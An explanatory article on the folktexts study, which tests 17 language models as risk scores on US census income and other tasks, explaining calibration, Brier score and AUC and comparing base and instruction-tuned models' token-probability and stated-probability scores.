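# Evaluating language models as risk scores: the folktexts study of calibration on US census data

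## How a census record becomes a risk score, and how the score is judged

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of an outcome for a particular person, such as a borrower repaying a loan or a defendant committing another offence. Lenders and courts usually get these scores from statistical models fitted to many past cases. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to offer a shortcut, because anyone can paste in a job applicant's CV and ask how likely the person is to do well in the job, without collecting any past cases.

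Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested whether the scores this shortcut produces match the facts about real people. They worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and presented the study in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They rewrote records from a US census survey as short text descriptions, had 17 language models score them, and checked the scores against the respondents' actual answers. They also released their tools as a software package, folktexts, so others can test more models the same way.

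"Evaluating language models as risk scores" examines whether a language model can express how uncertain an outcome is, a narrower question than whether it predicts well. Most existing tests of language models could not measure this ability.

### Outcome uncertainty

A typical benchmark for language models is a set of questions with one right answer each, such as exam questions or school maths problems. Machine learning researchers call such a task realizable, because some predictor could in principle get every case right. If a model splits its probability between two answers to a chemistry question, the uncertainty comes from a gap in what the model has learned, since the question has only one right answer.

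A person's census answers rarely determine their income. For example, two men might give the Census Bureau the same ten answers. Both are 53, white, married and born in New York, and both have a bachelor's degree and work 20 hours a week as self-employed musicians. One earned $30,000 last year. The other, whose old recordings still sell, earned $90,000. A predictor that uses only the ten answers must give both men the same score, so it cannot be certain and right about both.

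Outcome uncertainty, which statisticians also call aleatoric uncertainty, is this remaining variation among people with the same recorded features. A task is unrealizable when the features do not determine the answer. Suppose 25 of every 100 people who match the musicians' description earn above $50,000. The best score for each of the 100 is then 0.25. A model that gave them all a score of 0 would be right about 75 of them but would badly underestimate how many in the group earn above $50,000.

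Cruz and colleagues chose unrealizable tasks to make it easier to separate good judgement of uncertainty from knowledge of the answers. The two are hard to separate on an exam benchmark, where an accurate model has to be confident. On a census task, the best possible predictor would often give a middling score, and it would need to know a good deal about the US population to pick the right one. Testers can also adjust the difficulty, because the outcome becomes more uncertain as they include fewer features in the description.

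### Calibration, Brier score and AUC

The main property that the study tests is calibration, which means agreement between scores and frequencies. Of all the people to whom a calibrated model gives a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome. In symbols, if *f(X)* is the score for a person with features *X*, and *Y* is 1 when the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise, then calibration requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *f(X)* = *r*) = *r*

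for every score *r* that the model actually gives.

An invented example shows how to measure miscalibration. Suppose a model scores 200 people. It gives 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 70 of those have the outcome. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.2, and 30 of those have it. The model ranks the two groups correctly, but 0.9 is too high for the first group and 0.2 is too low for the second.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between scores and observed frequencies. To compute it, Cruz and colleagues sort people by score into ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. Within each bin they compare the number of people who have the outcome with the number that the scores imply, which is simply the sum of the scores:

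ECE = (1/*n*) × Σ |*Yₘ* − *Rₘ*|, summed over the bins *m* = 1, …, 10

Here *n* is the total number of people, *Yₘ* is the number of people in bin *m* who have the outcome, and *Rₘ* is the sum of the scores in that bin. In the example, only two bins contain anyone. The scores of 0.9 add up to 90, compared with 70 actual cases, and the scores of 0.2 add up to 20, compared with 30. The ECE is therefore (20 + 10)/200 = 0.15, where 0 would be perfect. The measure is somewhat crude, because a score that is too high and one that is too low cancel out if they are in the same bin. The paper therefore also reports a second version, whose bins follow the quantiles of the scores, and the Brier score.

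The Brier score is the mean squared difference between risk score and outcome, so lower is better, and it needs no bins. Among the people with a score of 0.9, the 70 with the outcome contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the 30 without it contribute 0.9² = 0.81 each, for a total of 25. The people with a score of 0.2 contribute 22 by the same arithmetic. The Brier score is therefore (25 + 22)/200 = 0.235.

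Some of that total is unavoidable. If a share *p* of a group has the outcome and everyone in the group gets the score *r*, the group's Brier score works out as

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from outcome uncertainty, and no choice of *r* can remove it. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the penalty for miscalibration. The two terms are 0.21 and 0.04 for the people who scored 0.9, and 0.21 and 0.01 for those who scored 0.2. Changing the scores to 0.7 and 0.3 removes both penalties. ECE then falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21, the lowest value possible when only each person's group is known.

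AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank people. It is the probability that a random person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random person who does not, with ties counting half. The example has 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, which makes 10,000 pairs. The person with the outcome has the higher score in 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs, and the scores tie in 4,200, so the AUC is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000 = 0.70. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Replacing the scores 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.7 and 0.3 does not change the AUC, because the order of the people stays the same.

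The table compares these two cases with two others. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct when a score above 0.5 counts as a yes.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.235 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |

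With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the ranking is as good as before, but every score is above 0.5, so the model predicts "yes" for all 200 people and is correct for half of them. Poor calibration can therefore lead to poor predictions even when the ranking is good. If everyone gets a score of 0.5 instead, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 0.5 is the base rate (the frequency of the outcome in the whole population). But identical scores can't separate the people who have the outcome from those who don't. Since a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between people at all, a useful risk score also needs a good AUC.

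The same reasoning gives a baseline for the study's main task, in which 37% of people have the outcome. A predictor that used no features and gave everyone a score of 0.37 would have an ECE of 0, a Brier score of about 0.23 and an AUC of 0.5.

### The census data and the five tasks

The records come from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Federal law makes participation mandatory, which keeps response rates high. The Bureau publishes an anonymised sample of the responses. Cruz and colleagues used the 2018 sample, which covers about 3.2 million people.

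*Evaluating language models as risk scores* takes its prediction tasks from folktables, a package that Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Retiring Adult* (2021) as a successor to UCI Adult. UCI Adult is a dataset of 48,842 people from a 1994 census survey, and its task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. More than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had relied on it. Ding and colleagues thought the threshold peculiar, since $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of US individual income in 1994 and at about the 88th or 89th among Black people and women. But they kept it in their main income task, ACSIncome, so that the new data could directly replace the old.

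Folktables provides each task as rows of numeric codes. The 2024 study keeps the same features and population filters but turns the rows into text. The five tasks are listed below with two accuracies that Ding and colleagues computed on the 2018 data. The first comes from predicting the more common answer for everyone, and the second from gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data.

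| Task | Outcome to predict | People covered | Same answer for all | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 a year | Workers over 16 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Change of address in the past year | Aged 18 to 35 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being in employment | Aged 16 to 90 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
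| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Workers over 16 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Even when trained on hundreds of thousands of records or more, the boosted trees get at least a fifth of cases wrong on every task. On ACSMobility, they are barely more accurate than giving the same answer every time. A better method might reduce these errors somewhat, but the results are consistent with the premise that the features leave much of the outcome undetermined.

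Most of the study concerns ACSIncome. Its ten features are age, class of worker (such as private company, government or self-employed), education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the household's reference person, weekly working hours, sex and race. The filter keeps people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least $100, which leaves 1,664,500 records. Cruz and colleagues drew about 160,000 of these at random as a test set.

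The folktexts study used a separate set of 1.5 million records to train two conventional models for comparison. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and many researchers regard it as the best method for data in tables. The language models got no training on these records and no worked examples in the prompt, so they had to rely on what they had learned from text. The comparison is deliberately unequal, because XGBoost serves to indicate roughly how well the ten features can predict the answer after training on 1.5 million records.

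### From record to prompt

A prompt has three parts: a sentence or two about the population, a list of the person's features, and a question. *Configuring prompts*, a guide to the folktexts package, includes as an example the real record that the musicians described above are based on.

The prompt begins by stating that the data describe a survey respondent and that the survey "was conducted among US residents in 2018". Logistic regression and XGBoost do not need this context because their training records define the population. A language model is trained on text about people from many countries and decades, and the right score depends on which population the description refers to. A 53-year-old musician with a given education and working hours might have a 25% chance of earning over $50,000 in the United States in 2018, but a much smaller chance in the United States in 1994 or in a poorer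 country. Without the opening sentence, a tester could not tell whether a bad score came from poor judgement of uncertainty or from a reasonable estimate for a different population.

The feature list follows, with one short line for each of the ten features. The first line is "The age is: 53 years old", and the rest cover the man's unincorporated business, his degree, marriage and occupation ("Musicians and singers"), New York, his status as the household's reference person, his 20-hour work week, his sex and his race. The software takes these phrases from the official codebook, which explains what each numeric code in the survey file means. Cruz and colleagues chose a plain bulleted list because earlier research on converting tables to text had found that it worked best.

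The question comes last. In the paper's example, it follows the census questionnaire in asking for the person's total income over the past 12 months; the package's version asks for the "estimated yearly income". The options are A for below $50,000 and B for above. The prompt then ends with "Answer:", so that the natural continuation is one of the two letters. The authors have published the records with their answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. This musician's recorded income is below $50,000, so the correct letter is A.

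### From prompt to score

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a single character. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A tester can therefore read off how much probability the model puts on "A" and how much on "B" without having it write anything. The token-probability score is the share that goes to the letter for the positive answer, here an income above $50,000:

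score = P(letter for "above") / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.72 and B a probability of 0.08 for the musician, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. B stands for "above", so the score is 0.08/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.10.

Language models often favour an option because of its letter or position, regardless of its content. To correct for this, Cruz and colleagues ask the question again with the options swapped, so that A now means "above". Suppose the model then gives A a probability of 0.27 and B 0.63. The score in this order is 0.27/0.90 = 0.30, three times as high as before for the same musician. The final score is the average of the two, 0.20. Since his income is below $50,000, he adds 0.20² = 0.04 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score. The ECE calculation groups him with everyone else whose score falls in the same bin.

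Dividing by P(A) + P(B) makes the two shares add up to 1, but it discards how much probability the model put on the two letters in total. A model that put 1% of its probability on them and 99% on other tokens could get the same score as a model that put nearly all of its probability on them. Cruz and colleagues kept the method because it is the usual one in tests of language models. They also ran an experiment in which the models state a probability as a number.

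Whether letter probabilities should work as risk scores depends partly on how a model was trained. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its probabilities are estimates of how a passage will continue, so if it has learned enough about American incomes, the probabilities it gives A and B could plausibly follow the real frequencies. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. That training rewards good answers, and it may well also lead the model to concentrate its probability on the likelier letter. Neither result is guaranteed, so the study measures both kinds of model.

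The 17 models include eight pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version: Llama 3 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, Mixtral in two sizes, Yi 34B and Gemma in two sizes. Both models in a pair share the same original training, so a difference between their scores points to the effect of the tuning. The seventeenth model is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which is instruction-tuned and has no public base version. The smallest model has 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the largest has 141 billion. All were recent in 2024, and much stronger systems have since replaced them.

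Users of folktexts can rerun the test on newer models, on their own machines or through a web service that exposes token probabilities. They can choose a different outcome, drop features, restrict the population (for example, to college graduates in California) or use another dataset. They can also reword the prompt, reorder its features, add worked examples or have a model reason in writing before it gives a probability. The default settings still reproduce the original prompts exactly, according to the release notes in folktexts' *Updates*.

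## What token probabilities showed: good ranking, poor calibration

On ACSIncome, most of the language models ranked people by income better than logistic regression did, but all of them gave poorly calibrated scores. Cruz and colleagues measured an AUC above logistic regression's 0.79 for 14 of the 17 models. The exceptions were the base version of Gemma 7B and both versions of Gemma 2B. The highest AUC among the language models was 0.86, compared with 0.90 for XGBoost. The ranking is impressive for models that had no training on the census records, but their expected calibration error (ECE) ran from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for logistic regression and 0.00 for XGBoost.

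The table gives the results for six of the models and the two conventional baselines. The last row shows what a constant score of 0.37, the base rate, would achieve.

| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 65% |
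| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 38% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 74% |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.37 for everyone | 0 | 0.233 | 0.50 | 63% |

Larger models tended to rank people better, but they were not reliably better calibrated. In the conference version of the paper, Cruz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on this one task and measured an AUC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.18.

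The models' ranking was not good on every task. On ACSTravelTime, 12 of the 17 models had a higher AUC than logistic regression. On ACSMobility none did, and the best model's AUC was 0.58, compared with 0.61 for logistic regression. On the employment and public coverage tasks, only the best models matched logistic regression.

### Why good ranking can go with poor accuracy

The base version of Llama 3 8B has an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of 38%. This could happen if nearly all of its scores are above 0.5, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The model would then predict a high income for nearly everyone, so its accuracy would be close to 37%, the share of people who have one.

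The tuned version of Gemma 2B is the extreme case. Its ECE and Brier score are both 0.63 and its accuracy is 37%, the same values it would get by giving every person a score of 1. Its AUC is still 0.73, because differences as small as that between 0.998 and 0.999 are enough to rank people. Seven of the 17 models were less accurate than a predictor that always answers "below $50,000".

Folktexts has an option to choose a better cut-off than 0.5 using a sample of records with known answers. A new cut-off can improve the accuracy of a model that ranks people well, but it doesn't change the scores.

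The Brier score allows a stricter comparison, which the paper does not make, with giving everyone the base rate of 0.37. That would score 0.233, and eight of the 17 models do worse: GPT-4o mini, both versions of Llama 3 8B, the tuned Llama 3 70B and all four Gemma models. Rounding makes it unclear whether a ninth, the base version of Mistral 7B, does too. The tuned Llama 3 70B shares the highest AUC of the 17, yet anyone who needed probabilities would have had a smaller squared error by using 0.37 for everyone. The best Brier score among the 17, 0.18 for the tuned Mixtral 8x7B, only equals that of logistic regression.

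### Under-confidence and over-confidence

Base models tend to be under-confident, with scores clustered near 0.5, while instruction-tuned models tend to be over-confident, often giving scores close to 0 or 1. Cruz and colleagues found this contrast in all eight pairs, though it was weakest for Yi 34B. If 85% of a group earn above $50,000, a model that gives them all a score of 0.55 is under-confident because it overestimates how uncertain their incomes are, and one that gives them all 0.98 is over-confident.

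ECE cannot tell these errors apart, because it ignores the direction of each gap. The paper therefore introduces a signed measure, the confidence bias:

*R*_bias = Σ (|*Bₘ*|/*n*) × [Conf(*Bₘ*) − Acc(*Bₘ*)], summed over the bins *m*

Here |*Bₘ*| is the number of people in bin *m*, and Acc is the share of them for whom the yes-or-no prediction is correct. Conf is the average probability the model gives to the answer it predicts, so a score of 0.2 counts as 0.8 confidence in "no". A positive total means over-confidence, and a negative one under-confidence.

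In the earlier example of two groups of 100 people, the model gives one group a score of 0.9 and the other 0.2, so its confidence in its predictions is 0.9 and 0.8. Its predictions are correct for 70% of each group. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 and 0.1, which average to a confidence bias of +0.15. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.4, the model would make the same predictions with a confidence of 0.6, and the bias would be −0.10.

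Because the gaps keep their signs, their sum over the bins equals average confidence minus overall accuracy. For Llama 3 70B, this bias is −0.07 in the base version and +0.22 in the tuned version, and both versions are right about 70% of the time. Tuning therefore raised average confidence from about 63% to about 91% with no gain in accuracy, and the AUC stayed at 0.86.

The claim in the paper's abstract that base models "consistently overestimate outcome uncertainty" is too strong by the paper's own measure. Confidence in the more likely of two answers is never below 0.5, so any model with an accuracy under 50% is over-confident by that measure. Three of the eight base models are in this position, Llama 3 8B and the two Gemmas. Llama 3 8B has an over-confidence bias of at least +0.12. Its scores may well cluster near 0.5, but if most of them are slightly above it, the model predicts a high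 income for people who mostly don't have one. All the base models give scores that differ too little from person to person.

### Adding features two at a time

Cruz and colleagues use "polarization" to describe the tuned models' shift towards scores near 0 and 1. A good predictor also gives extreme scores when the features nearly determine the answer, so polarization is a problem only if the scores stay as extreme when the features are less informative.

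Cruz and colleagues first gave both versions of Mixtral 8x7B only two features, place of birth and race, which reveal little about income. They then added two more at a time, ending with occupation and weekly work hours. The table shows the results, where spread is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Features added | Base: spread | Base: ECE | Base: AUC | Tuned: spread | Tuned: ECE | Tuned: AUC |
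|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth, race | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Household relationship, class of worker | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Marital status, sex | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Age, education | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Occupation, weekly hours | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

With two features, the base model is almost perfectly calibrated, but only because it gives nearly everyone a score close to the true base rate of 0.37. With more features, it ranks people much better, but its scores spread out very little, so its expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0.01 to 0.17. The average score stays between 0.36 and 0.40 throughout, so this particular base model's scores cluster near the base rate rather than near 0.5.

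XGBoost gives a rough benchmark for how spread out the scores should be. For a calibrated predictor, the Brier score equals *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of the scores, where *p* is the base rate. XGBoost's Brier score of 0.13 with all ten features therefore implies a variance of about 0.10, or a spread (standard deviation) of about 0.32. The base model's spread is far lower, at 0.06. The tuned model's spread reaches 0.34 with just four features, even though its AUC with those features is only 0.63.

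That early jump is good evidence of polarization, because the model gives extreme scores long before the features justify them. The paper's claim that polarization occurs "regardless of true data uncertainty" is slightly too strong, since the tuned model's spread grows from 0.16 to 0.41 as features are added.

The experiment covers only one pair of models and one order of features, so it cannot show how quickly other tuned models' scores become extreme. Mixtral 8x7B is also unusual because tuning slightly improved its ECE on the full task. In a broader test, Cruz and colleagues tracked ECE and AUC for five pairs of Llama and Mistral models as they added features, but did not report the spread of the scores. The base models' calibration tended to worsen with more features, as Mixtral's had, and the tuned models showed no clear trend.

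Another experiment suggests that tuning changes the spread of the scores more than the information they are based on. Cruz and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time among people and measured how much the AUC fell, which shows how heavily the ranking depends on that feature. The base and tuned versions of the same model relied on similar features, but XGBoost's pattern was different. For example, the Llama 3 models relied more on occupation, while XGBoost relied more on age and working hours.

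### How often tuning worsened calibration

Cruz and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning generally worsens the calibration of multiple-choice answers. They report results for all five tasks, so readers can count how often ECE rose.

| Task | Pairs with a higher ECE after tuning |
|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6 of 8 |
| ACSEmployment | 5 of 8 |
| ACSMobility | 6 of 8 |
| ACSTravelTime | 8 of 8 |
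| ACSPublicCoverage | 4 of 8 |
| All tasks | 29 of 40 |

"Generally" is a fair word for increases in 29 of 40 comparisons, but the other 11 showed no increase. The two Gemma pairs account for nine of the 29 increases, including some of the largest. Without them, the count is 20 of 30. The 40 comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same eight pairs.

Tuning helped Llama 3 8B on the public coverage task. Only 30% of the people in the task have public insurance, and the base model's accuracy was also 30%, which suggests that it predicted coverage for almost everyone. Tuning raised its accuracy to 71% and cut its ECE from 0.41 to 0.11. When a base model's scores are far too high on average, the benefit of lowering most of them can outweigh the harm from making them more extreme.

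### Later results on questions with right answers

More recent studies of question answering have found a more uniform effect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six newer pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and found that ECE was higher after tuning in all six. They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. When they prompted the tuned models exactly like base models, ECE was still 0.131 higher on average, and the template added another 0.027.

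Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three pairs of untuned and tuned models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and found a higher ECE after tuning in all nine comparisons. The increase varied a lot. Mistral 7B's ECE on MMLU rose from 0.012 to 0.223 while its accuracy barely changed, but Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on easy science questions rose only from 0.080 to 0.085. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports an increase from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B on factual questions.

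All these questions have right answers, so the results do not measure how well a model estimates uncertainty about outcomes. Cruz and colleagues argue that such tests can even hide poor estimates of this uncertainty, because polarized scores can be mistaken for poor estimates of the model's own knowledge.

Base models also look much better calibrated on exam questions. Their ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 in the MMLU comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but between 0.14 and 0.25 on ACSIncome in the census study. The two studies used different models as well as different tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison. A model can also have a low ECE simply because it is close to guessing. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the base model Pythia-7B had an ECE of 0.13 and its tuned version, Dolly, 0.36, but Pythia's answers were almost as uncertain as random guesses.

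Some researchers now use base models to correct the confidence scores of tuned ones. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a tuned model answer a question, then uses the probability that its base version assigns to the words of that answer as the confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, this reduced the ECE from 0.173 to 0.031. A linear transformation of the tuned model's internal state worked nearly as well, at 0.039, which suggests that tuning does not erase the information needed for good calibration.

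*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead rescaled the tuned model's probabilities with a single number, the temperature, to bring them closer to the base model's. Changing the temperature makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing which answer comes first. For 12 tuned models on medical exam questions, the average ECE fell from 0.319 to 0.051.

Both methods depend on a well-calibrated base model, but none of the eight base models that Cruz and colleagues tested was well calibrated on ACSIncome. Copying a base model's probabilities could therefore replace scores that are too extreme with scores that are too close together. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues tried their method on tasks where the outcome itself is uncertain.

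### Proposed causes

The census study compared the scores of finished models without varying their training, so it cannot identify which part of instruction tuning causes polarization. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier research. One is that reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, may score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, so training makes the model more confident. The other is preference collapse, in which training on people's preferred answers shifts probability from reasonable alternatives to a single option.

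*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) partly blames benchmarks for poor calibration. Most give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding confident guesses.

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They measured Olmo2 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. Its ECE on trivia questions was 0.163 after training on example answers, 0.196 after training on preferences between answers and 0.212 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Because calibration got worse at each later stage, a single training method is unlikely to be responsible. Tan and colleagues still regard the mechanism as an open question.

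## What changes when the model is asked to state a probability

Instruction-tuned models usually give better calibrated scores when they state a probability as a number than when the score is computed from the probabilities they assign to the answer letters. Cruz and colleagues tested all 17 models both ways on all five census tasks. For GPT-4o mini on ACSIncome, stating a number lowers expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.24 to 0.05, close to logistic regression's 0.03, while AUC falls slightly, from 0.85 to 0.83. Among tuned models, the improvement varies a lot between tasks, and some of the best calibrated scores carry no information about who has the outcome.

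### How the model states a number

The new prompt describes the person as before but drops the options A and B. It asks "What is the probability that this person's yearly income is above $50,000?" and ends with "Answer (between 0 and 1):". The software then adds "0." to start the answer, so the natural continuation is a digit.

The model runs twice. On the first pass, the software keeps the numeric token with the highest probability, for example 3, and adds it to the prompt to make "0.3". If the most likely numeric token on the second pass is 5, the stated probability is 0.35. The code also has to allow for models with tokens that hold several digits, according to the maintainers' technical documentation (socialfoundations, *folktexts package*).

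In this format, a model cannot answer 1, give a range, decline to answer or reason before giving a number. With one digit per token, it has only 100 possible answers, from 0.00 to 0.99. The method also uses only the most likely digit at each position. If a model gives 2 a probability of 0.40 as the first digit and 7 a probability of 0.35, the answer starts with 0.2, even though the model was almost as likely to start with 0.7.

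Cruz and colleagues had reason to expect that asking for a probability would improve calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five tuned chat models on factual questions and found that the models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for answer probabilities. Asking for several possible answers, each with a probability, often helped further. On science questions, ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four. The benefit was less consistent for Llama 2. On the science questions, Claude 1's ECE was higher for stated confidence in a single guess (0.265) than for answer probabilities (0.216).

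The comparison by Tian and colleagues differs from the census study in two ways. Token probabilities were not available for many of the models, so the team estimated answer probabilities by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. The questions also had right answers, so a stated probability was a measure of the model's confidence in its own answer, not of uncertainty about an outcome.

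### Results on the five tasks

The table compares the two kinds of score for the nine tuned models. The ECE columns are simple averages of the published figures.

| Task | Average ECE, token probability | Average ECE, stated | Models with lower ECE when stated | Models with lower AUC when stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.32 | 0.19 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| ACSEmployment | 0.26 | 0.09 | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
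| ACSMobility | 0.29 | 0.13 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| ACSTravelTime | 0.33 | 0.12 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 0.27 | 0.13 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| All tasks | 0.29 | 0.13 | 38 of 45 | 28 of 45 |

Of the seven cases without an improvement in ECE, one is a tie and six are worse. Four of those six come from Yi 34B, which improves only on travel time, and the other two from Llama 3 8B.

Stated probabilities also get better Brier scores than token probabilities. On ACSIncome, GPT-4o mini scores 0.16 and three Mixtral models (both versions of 8x7B and the tuned 8x22B) score 0.17. All four beat logistic regression's 0.18, which no model did with token probabilities, but XGBoost is still well ahead.

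Asking base models to state a probability improves their ECE in 19 of 40 cases, worsens it in 20 and leaves it unchanged in one. Some seem to give almost everyone the same number. On ACSIncome, the base version of Gemma 2B has an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, an AUC of 0.50 and an accuracy of 63%. These are the scores it would get by stating 0 for every person. A zero is a plausible digit to follow "0." regardless of whom the prompt describes.

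The tuned models are also much less over-confident on ACSIncome. Their average confidence is now close to their accuracy, and the base models are more over-confident than the tuned ones.

### Why the ranking often gets worse

Cruz and colleagues report "small but consistent" drops in AUC on four of the five tasks. Among the nine tuned models, the drops are consistent on only three of those four, because AUC rises for five models on public coverage. Some drops are also large, with Yi 34B falling from 0.65 to 0.50 on travel time and Gemma 2B from 0.73 to 0.50 on income.

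The paper's proposed explanation for the lower AUC is ties. Token-probability scores vary continuously, but each model states only a few different numbers, so many people get the same score. Suppose four people have scores of 0.84, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.31, and only the first two earn above $50,000. They form four pairs of one high earner and one low earner, and the high earner has the higher score in each, so the AUC is 1. If the model instead states 0.85, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30, the second and third people tie. A tie counts as half, so the AUC falls to 3.5/4 = 0.875, although no score has changed by more than 0.02.

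*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a study of risk prediction for hospital patients, measured how coarse stated probabilities are. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, estimated the risk of death for 3,228 intensive care patients without reasoning first. Seven values made up 75% of gpt-oss-120b's stated probabilities and 87% of Qwen3-14B's, whereas the seven most common token-probability scores covered only 11% and 14% of patients.

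Ties probably explain part of the loss, but Cruz and colleagues did not test this. They could have rounded the token-probability scores to the same few values and measured how far the AUC fell. Ties cannot explain the results on the employment task, where AUC rises for all nine tuned models. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.87, which rounding its token-probability scores alone would be very unlikely to cause. Changing the prompt must also affect which information about the person the score reflects.

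### Calibrated but uninformative scores

According to the paper, at least one language model produces "remarkably well-calibrated" scores on each task. The next table lists the tuned model with the lowest ECE for stated probabilities on each task, along with GPT-4o mini's ECE.

| Task | Best calibrated tuned model | ECE | AUC | GPT-4o mini's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | GPT-4o mini | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
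| ACSEmployment | Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B (tied) | 0.04 | 0.79 and 0.71 | 0.23 |
| ACSMobility | Gemma 2B | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| ACSTravelTime | Yi 34B | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Mixtral 8x22B | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On two of the five tasks, the best calibrated tuned model ranks people no better than chance. Gemma 2B's ECE on ACSMobility drops from 0.73 to 0.02 when it is asked to state a probability, the largest improvement in the 45 comparisons. But its scores are no more useful than giving everyone the base rate of about 0.26. None of the nine tuned models has an AUC above 0.54 on this task when it states a number.

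GPT-4o mini's ECE is more than four times as high on employment and on moving house as it is on income. The tuned Llama 3 70B is better calibrated on employment, with an ECE of 0.05, than on income, where its ECE is 0.25. Its AUC of 0.88 and Brier score of 0.14 on employment are slightly better than those of logistic regression, although it had no training on the records. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both use the same survey. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users will probably always need some records with known outcomes to check a model.

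### Is either number the model's belief?

A tuned model might put 97% of its probability on the letter for "above $50,000" but write 0.70 when asked for the probability. The study shows that the two methods give different scores for the same people, and that the stated scores of tuned models usually match the observed frequencies better. It does not establish which score reflects the model's actual belief.

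One interpretation is that the stated probability better reflects how likely the model considers the outcome. Someone who thought there was a 70% chance of a high income would always pick "above" on a multiple-choice question. A model trained to pick good answers might do the same, putting nearly all its probability on one letter while still treating the income as uncertain. The letter's probability would then measure how likely the model is to choose that answer rather than how likely the outcome is. This would explain why token-probability scores are polarized.

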